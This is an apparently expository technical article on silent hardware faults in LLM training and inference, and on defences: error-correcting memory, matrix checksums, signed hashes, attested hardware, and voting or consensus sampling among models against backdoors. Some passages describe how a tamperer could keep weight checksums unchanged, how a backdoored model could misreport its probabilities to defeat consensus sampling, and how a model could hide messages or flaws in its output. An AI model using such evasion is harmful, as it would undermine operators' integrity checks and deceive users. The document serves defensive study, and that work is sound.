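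Meta (2025) puts the current rate at about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips from causes like cosmic rays. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips, about the number Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, would have about 16 with silent faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated an incident occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both figures include only corruption that the companies noticed or could estimate.

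Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and ran identical training on each of them and on a healthy machine. The errors came in bursts and varied greatly between machines. In one experiment, three machines made no errors, while on another nearly 3% of attention's outputs were wrong. Although the training loss stayed almost the same as on healthy hardware, the weights gradually drifted from the correct ones. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines worked about as well as the one fine-tuned on the healthy machine. But one model's loss jumped near the end of training, and it scored zero on a reading test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

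Developers who watch only the loss during training can miss corruption for a long time. Meta warns that errors can also bypass privacy and integrity rules when a model is in use. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show how often faulty hardware disables a model's refusals.

Meta tests every machine every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs very short tests alongside normal work. According to Meta (2022), the short tests find 70% of the faults within 15 days that the maintenance tests find in about six months. Only the maintenance tests find the other 30%. Some faults appear only with particular data or at particular temperatures, and a chip that passes today may wear out next month. Many operators therefore want to check the calculations directly.

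### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. A small version, the extended Hamming code, protects four data bits with four check bits. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 each make the number of 1s even in one group:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

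The data 1011 becomes 0110011. An eighth bit, here 0, makes the total number of 1s even.

If position 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 become odd, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position to correct. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only group 1 becomes odd, just as it would if position 1 alone had flipped. But a single flip would have made the total odd, and the total is still even, so the memory reports an error that it can't correct.

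Three flips can make the code correct the wrong bit. If positions 5, 6 and 7 flip, group 4 and the total become odd, as if position 4 alone had flipped. The memory "corrects" position 4 and returns 1100 instead of 1011. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports two triple flips that graphics cards miscorrected in this way. NVIDIA has recommended error-correcting memory as the main defense against Rowhammer attacks that flip bits on graphics cards, but *GPUThor* (2026) shows that this protection is not enough.

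Larger blocks need relatively fewer check bits. A common design uses eight for every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. But the error-correcting code protects only stored data, so it can't detect a wrong multiplication. It also can't detect when someone uses a program to deliberately change a weight, because the memory computes valid check bits for whatever a program writes to it.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

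Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In 1984, Huang and Abraham introduced a way to check such multiplications without repeating them. Their method appends a row of column sums to the first matrix. After the multiplication, the last row of the result should equal the sum of the rows above it.

For example, suppose the weights W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs X have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The column sums of W are (4, 6), and multiplying them by X gives (62, 72). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a fault has turned 43 into 47:

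| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product, row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| Product, row 2 | 47 | 50 |
| Sum of these rows | 66 | 72 |
| Expected from the checksum | 62 | 72 |

The first column's sum is 4 too large. To find the row, the computer uses a second checksum that counts row 1 once and row 2 twice. This checksum should be 105, but the faulty column gives 19 + 2 × 47 = 113, which is 8 too large. Since 8/4 = 2, the error is in row 2, and subtracting 4 from 47 restores the correct value, 43. This correction works if each column contains at most one error.

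Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and one checksum row adds only 17 million. The actual slowdown is larger than these counts suggest. *Not All Errors Are Equal* notes that checksums require extra memory access, and memory speed usually limits how fast language models generate text, so it proposes checksums only for selected multiplications. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) measured an average overhead of 12% for protected multiplications on a Huawei AI chip, compared with over 200% for duplicated execution.

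Because the weights stay fixed while a model runs, the operator can compute their column sums once and store them. A later mismatch also reveals accidental changes to the weights. A tamperer can avoid detection by adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting 0.1 from another in the same column. Even with a second checksum that multiplies each weight by its row number before summing, changes of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1 in the first three rows of a column leave both checksums unchanged.

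### How much rounding error to allow

With whole numbers the two sums match exactly, but with floating-point arithmetic they round differently, so the check needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, it causes false alarms, and if it is too large, errors go unnoticed.

The classical tolerance is proportional to Ku, where K is the number of products in each sum and u measures the rounding error of the number format. Its theory requires Ku to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. When Ma and colleagues used the classical tolerance with bfloat16, it caused false alarms on healthy machines.

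Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 correct multiplications and extrapolated a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the results:

| Flipped bit | Effect on the number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of exponent | Multiplies or divides it by at least 65,536 | 166 of 200 |
| Lower half of exponent | Multiplies or divides it by 2 to 256 | 138 of 200 |
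| Sign | Reverses its sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper digit bits | Changes it by about 3 to 49% | 10 of 200 |
| Lower digit bits | Changes it by about 0.4 to 3% | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76% of exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It can miss even a flip in the upper half of the exponent, because a flip that shrinks a number to almost zero changes the sum by only about the number's original size.

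One false alarm per million multiplications may still be too many. A model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices per layer performs 224 of these multiplications for each token it generates, so it would raise a false alarm about every 4,500 tokens. That hardly matters if the computer only repeats the multiplication, but it would be very expensive if every alarm restarted a training run on thousands of chips.

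Gao and colleagues calculate the tolerance from the spread of the numbers in each matrix. In tests with medium-sized bfloat16 matrices, their method detected more than 99.8% of flips in the top five exponent bits, but at most 20% of those in the lowest exponent bit. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. Checking the result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits would be about 1,000 times more sensitive, but engineers would have to modify the multiplication program.

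These detection rates come from artificial bit flips, and real defects have proved harder to detect. Ma and colleagues ran checksums on their 15 faulty machines in the 32-bit format, where the classical tolerance is valid. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one machine. Errors on the other machines may have been too small to detect or occurred outside the multiplications. The checks also slowed the chips, which may have made errors rarer.

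### Checking attention and training steps

Attention is harder to check than a single matrix multiplication because it includes softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax is not linear, so the column sums of its input don't determine the column sums of its output.

*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides attention into three sections and checks each one separately. It focuses on extreme errors, meaning infinite values, results that are not numbers, and values so large that they soon become one of these. Injecting an infinite value into one of the matrices used to calculate attention scores made it impossible to continue training in 92 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

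Ordinary checksums can detect an infinite value but can't locate it, because the division that normally gives its row number becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. ATTNChecker instead searches for the extreme value and reconstructs the correct one from the checksum and the other entries. It corrected every injected error in four fairly small language models and slowed training by 7% on average. Liang and colleagues tested ATTNChecker with only one error per run, and it isn't designed to catch the smaller errors that Ma and colleagues mostly observed.

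*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) derives a single checksum for the entire attention operation, including softmax. Adding the checksum to their chip design increases its area by 5.3% and its energy use by less than 1.9%.

Small errors can still do lasting damage during training. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that faults in the queries and keys, which attention uses to calculate its scores, barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest differences at the end. They therefore compute the queries and keys twice and compare the bits, which requires no rounding tolerance. For most other parts of the forward calculation, they look for sudden changes in the size of the model's internal values. Together with a method for protecting the training updates, these checks add 1.65%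 to 6.76% to the running time.

Repeating a computation on the same chip detects temporary faults, the only kind Xia and colleagues consider. A chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake both times, and Meta attributes many silent errors to such defects. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare group of machines that repeats the work of a different group at each training step. With 1,000 groups, the spare adds 0.1% to the hardware and checks each group once every 1,000 steps on average. If their results differ, the operator still has to work out which group is wrong and how long the problem has lasted.

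### Hashes, signatures and attested hardware

Google has used software checksums to detect accidental corruption in stored data for two decades. Detecting tampering requires a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. The developer publishes the hash of the approved weights, and the operator recomputes it and checks that the two match before loading the weights. Hashing eight billion two-byte weights takes eight seconds at two gigabytes per second.

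An attacker who can replace the weights may also be able to replace a hash stored next to them, so the developer signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one.

Attested hardware lets people who use a model over the internet verify its weights, which they can't check directly. The chip contains a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. At startup it hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the weights. The user sends a random number, and the chip signs a message that contains the hashes and the number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old message. The user then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

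This gives a strong guarantee that the weights are the approved ones. It covers every possible change to any number of weights, in a model of any size, whereas a bit-flip certificate covers only a few kinds of change in a small network. It does so by rejecting all changes, including harmless ones. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Nobody can find two files with the same hash.
- The secret keys stay secret.
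- The approved software has no flaw that lets someone bypass the check.
- The chip withstands physical tampering.
- The weights don't change after the check, or the operator repeats it often enough.

Hashes and signatures don't guarantee that the approved weights behave well. A signature is still valid if someone planted a hidden behavior in the model before the developer signed it. Each fine-tuned or compressed version also has a new hash, so someone has to test and approve it again.

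### When the holder of the weights is the tamperer

Hashes and signatures help people who want to know whether the weights have changed. They don't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from using an altered copy, since that person can skip the check. Others could demand an attestation before using that person's service, but this doesn't prevent private use.

A developer can make tampering harder by encrypting a model's weights and sending the decryption key only to chips that attest to running approved software. The computer's owner can then run the model but can't read or edit it. As with self-destructing circuits, the protection depends on the hardware resisting attacks by its owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. It also doesn't protect models whose weights are already public, or any model once a single readable copy leaks.

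### Restarting or voting

When a check fails, the computer can repeat the calculation or go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. Voting hides the fault without an interruption but needs at least three copies of the calculation. Suppose that checks add 12% to the cost of each attempt, that they catch every fault, and that an attempt fails with probability p. Repeating the calculation until it succeeds then costs on average

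1.12/(1 − p)

times as much as one unprotected attempt. This reaches 3, the cost of triplication, only when p is about 0.63.

Von Neumann's machines fail too often for repeating failed steps to be practical. If each of 2,500 gates fails with probability 0.005, all of them work in only about four out of a million steps, so a machine that relied on repetition would need about 280,000 attempts per step. Modern chips fail so rarely that detecting faults and restarting is usually much more efficient. If each of the six silent corruption incidents during Llama 3 training had set training back three hours, the total loss would have been 18 hours, or 1.4% of the 54 days.

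Recovery is faster when less work has to be repeated. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates and repeat only the latest training step. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Correcting the error immediately can be faster still. Liang and colleagues estimate that restoring a checkpoint and repeating a step adds more than 200% to the time for that step, while their correction adds less than 10%.

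Operators also need spare machines to replace faulty ones. More than 11% of the AI chips in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or sit idle as replacements, according to ServerNews (2026). That figure covers all kinds of failure and is still far below the 200% extra hardware that triplication requires.

Checking for faults and restarting takes less computation than running three copies, but it also protects less. Restarting helps only if a check detects the fault, and checksums missed most of the real defects that Ma and colleagues studied. Running three copies on separate machines and taking the majority result corrects any arithmetic error, however small, that affects only one copy, provided that correct copies produce identical bits. Voting also avoids the delay of restarting, which a training run can tolerate but a network that steers a vehicle cannot.

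## Voting among whole models

A majority vote among identical copies of a language model corrects independent hardware faults but not mistakes that the model has learned. If someone planted a backdoor (harmful behavior triggered by a secret input) in the weights, every copy contains it. To outvote such failures, the operator needs a set of different models, in which each whole model is a component that may fail.

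Different models can still fail together. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so a misconception in that text can lead to a common-cause failure.

### What a shared cause does to a vote

Suppose three models each answer 5% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, the formula for triple modular redundancy gives an error rate for the majority vote of 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

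Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared cause that makes all three models wrong at once. Each model then errs independently on 0.03/0.98, or 3.06%, of the remaining questions. The majority is wrong with probability

0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.0306² − 2 × 0.0306³) ≈ 0.023.

The vote now reduces the error to a little under half of a single model's error, instead of a seventh. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below 2%.

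*Odds Law* (2026) generalizes this. In some situations each model is more likely to be wrong than right, and a large committee gets those cases wrong however many models vote. If the votes have a correlation of γ, then n voters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of wrong votes varies as much as it would among that many. This number never exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

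### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem, since copies of a program share its bugs. In the late 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two separately written programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system responded to disagreement by turning its signals red.

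The expected benefit of voting depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

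The programs then ran on a million further tests. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all occurred at both universities, so separating the programmers did not prevent them. One possible reason is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone.

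Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that these critics misdescribed the work, which concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on models from several developers and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs with a majority vote.

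If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures. The average of 131 covers all 17,296 possible groups of three, of which 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times on average, which is slightly worse than a single program.

Testing can identify the bad groups when they fail this often, but not when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, engineers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

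### Correlated errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both answered wrongly. On the first leaderboard this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On the second it was 60%, compared with 33%.

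Random guessing is a low baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a tempting option misleads a vote as much as a shared flaw does. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure is

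κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy. If c_exp is 0.80 and c_obs is 0.90, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

This means that a vote removes a smaller share of the mistakes better models make. These models do not necessarily fail together more often overall, because they make fewer mistakes.

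Measuring how often pairs of models err together is not enough to predict how often a majority vote will be wrong. Suppose that three models each err half the time, and that any two of them err independently of each other. With these same pairwise error rates, the majority is wrong 75% of the time if the number of models that err is always zero or two, but 25% of the time if it is always one or three.

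Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all models fail at once, which no vote can correct. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Chen also found that combining models rarely beats the best single one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

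How independent two models are also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and reported a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 other tasks and reported a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. So an operator has to measure independence on the behavior that matters. All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and their results may not carry over to harmful answers.

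### Why text is hard to vote on

When models vote on a yes-or-no decision, the operator can choose how many votes to require. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 such votes by 28 models. Choosing the threshold based on how serious each kind of error is, instead of always requiring a majority, lowered their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50.

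A vote on free text rarely produces a majority because models seldom write identical answers. If two good models choose the same next token 90% of the time, they write the same 500-token answer with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. Another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it may make the same mistakes as the voters. Kim and colleagues found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

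A tampered model can also hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking answer, or a security flaw in a long program, so that no judge can reliably find it by inspection.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid comparing meanings by using the probability that each model gives to an answer. There are k models, and the operator assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

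1. Pick one model at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

In any one attempt, step 1 produces a given answer with a probability equal to the average of all k numbers. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest. This cannot exceed the average over the s safe models, whatever the other models do. Adding up all harmful answers and all R attempts gives a worst-case guarantee over the choice of unsafe models:

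P(harmful answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

Nobody has to define "harmful" for the algorithm, because the inequality holds for every possible set of answers.

For example, suppose that k = 3 and s = 2, and that someone has tampered with the third model so that it always gives a harmful answer. To keep the example small, there are only three possible answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Tampered model | Average of the two lowest |
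|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 70% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Harmless B | 29.99% | 59.99% | 0% | 15% |
| Harmful | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

When the tampered model proposes the harmful answer, the average of all three probabilities is about 33%, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.01/33, or 0.03%. When a safe model proposes answer A, the average is 37%, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 20/37, or about 55%.

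The last column adds up to Z = 0.35, the chance that one attempt produces an accepted answer. With R = 10 attempts, the algorithm gives no answer with probability (1 − 0.35)¹⁰, or 1.3%. The theorem limits the risk of a harmful answer to 10 × 0.01% = 0.1%, and the actual risk is about 0.03%. Picking one of the three models at random would give a harmful answer a third of the time.

### What consensus sampling assumes

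The safe models must give similar probabilities to the same answers, because without overlap the algorithm may never answer. The overlap, 70% in the example, is the sum over all answers of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s.

Two safe models overlap very little on long texts, even when they differ only in style. If one writes "big" rather than "large" 60% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, their overlap after 1,000 independent choices like this is below two in a billion. If a third model has been tampered with and never writes the same texts as these two, the algorithm would need more than a billion attempts on average, and allowing that many would make the bound on risk useless. Kalai and colleagues note that real choices are not independent, because a good model tends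 to keep to the style in which a text began. They also suggest steering all the models toward one standard way of answering, but they leave the problem largely to future research.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers and identifies unsafe models over time. But Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always answers can guarantee, for a single prompt, a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models. This factor is about 2.9 in the example but very large when there is little overlap.

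The program that runs the algorithm must also be trustworthy, and it must calculate the probabilities itself. If the tampered model in the example reported its own probabilities, it could give 0.01% for the harmful answer. All three probabilities would then be equal, and the algorithm would accept the answer every time the tampered model proposed it. An operator with access to all the models' weights can calculate the probabilities directly, but someone who combines models from several companies over the internet has to trust the probabilities the companies send.

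Finally, enough models have to be safe on the given prompt. This assumption is more plausible for backdoors than for prompts that get past refusals. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some manipulated prompts already work on many models from different developers. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so small risks add up over many prompts.

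Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts. Two sources drew ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts with R = 1 and for none with R = 4. But both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely and the test avoided the main difficulty. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

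### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Self-correction needs only one model, which may have been tampered with. To answer a question, the user asks the model several related random questions instead, and the answers to these together determine the answer to the original.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* with a program that adds numbers modulo n. Suppose n = 100, so 37 + 85 = 22, and the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, including this one. The user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for 37 + 58 and 85 − 58. The answers are 95 and 27, and the program adds them to get 22. Any of the three steps may be wrong, but the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result.

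But a tamperer would choose which sums to corrupt. They could corrupt every sum that starts with 37, which is only 1% of all sums, and every attempt would then include a corrupted sum. The method can withstand chosen errors only if each question, on its own, looks like a random question.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of n numbers. To find the output for an input x*, they choose two random points on a line through x*, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. A tampered model that is accurate on most inputs is therefore probably accurate at both points. They draw a straight line through the two outputs and extend it to x*, then repeat this with new points and take the median of the results.

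For example, suppose the correct output along the line is 2 + 3t, where t is the distance from x*. At t = 0.9 the model gives the correct value, 4.70, and at t = 0.8 it gives 4.41 instead of 4.40. The line through these values reaches 2.09 at t = 0, where the correct output is 2. A backdoor that makes the model output 500 at x* has no effect on this estimate, because the procedure never runs the model at x*. But the estimate is off by 0.09, nine times the model's error at t = 0.8.

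The theorem states that if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on all but a small share of inputs, the corrected output is within δ of a reference function at every input, including those that trigger a backdoor, except with negligible probability. The reference function depends on the true data but not on the model, so the tamperer cannot influence it. The number of questions does not grow with n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar theorems for two other kinds of function:

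| Correct outputs are close to | What the method produces | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | One output at a time | Errors can grow about n-fold |
| A polynomial of degree d | One output at a time | Errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d |
| A sum of parities of yes-or-no inputs, each with a substantial weight | A complete new model | It needs new labeled data |

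The last kind includes shallow decision trees. Any accurate model must contain the same heavily weighted parities, whether or not someone tampered with it. The method uses the model to find these parities, then estimates their weights from the new data.

These guarantees matter because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes plant backdoors that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography. Self-correction removes even these backdoors. The user does not have to trust the model and can test its average accuracy on a sample.

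The user does need to know what kind of function the correct outputs follow, and these theorems also require inputs spread uniformly over a known region, such as all strings of n bits. Neither condition holds for language models. Realistic prompts are a tiny fraction of all strings of tokens, and nobody knows a simple formula for which of them a model should refuse. There is also no known way to replace a request with random ones whose correct answers reveal whether to refuse the original. Rewording the request would not be enough, because a tamperer could corrupt the model's answers to all similar requests.

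### The voter and the cost

In majority voting, consensus sampling and self-correction, a program outside the models makes the final choice, so anyone who controls that program controls the output. The program is much simpler than a model. Given the probabilities, consensus sampling only has to sort k numbers, calculate two averages and draw a random number. Engineers can check such a program thoroughly and run it on attested hardware, but the code that draws answers from the models and calculates their probabilities must also be trustworthy. Like smoothing, voting does not restrain someone who has downloaded a model.

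Running three models of the same size takes about three times the computation of running one. In the consensus sampling example, the algorithm makes 2.8 attempts per prompt on average, and all three models have to evaluate each attempt. Evaluating a finished text is faster than writing it, because a transformer can process all the text's tokens at once.

Training different models takes far more computing than copying one. Meta used about 16,000 chips during 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about 864,000 chip-days. Training two more models separately at this scale would add about 1.7 million chip-days, and the models would still share mistakes if Meta trained them on the same text. By contrast, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of an ordinary program.

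Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would separate out the most critical functions and replicate only those. Similarly, an operator of a language model could have several small, separately trained models vote on whether to answer a request, and let one large model write the answer. Consensus sampling would work well for this vote if the safe models agreed, because their yes-or-no outputs would overlap almost completely. But the guarantee would cover only the decision whether to answer. If someone had tampered with the large model, it could still put a security flaw into a program written for a legitimate request.
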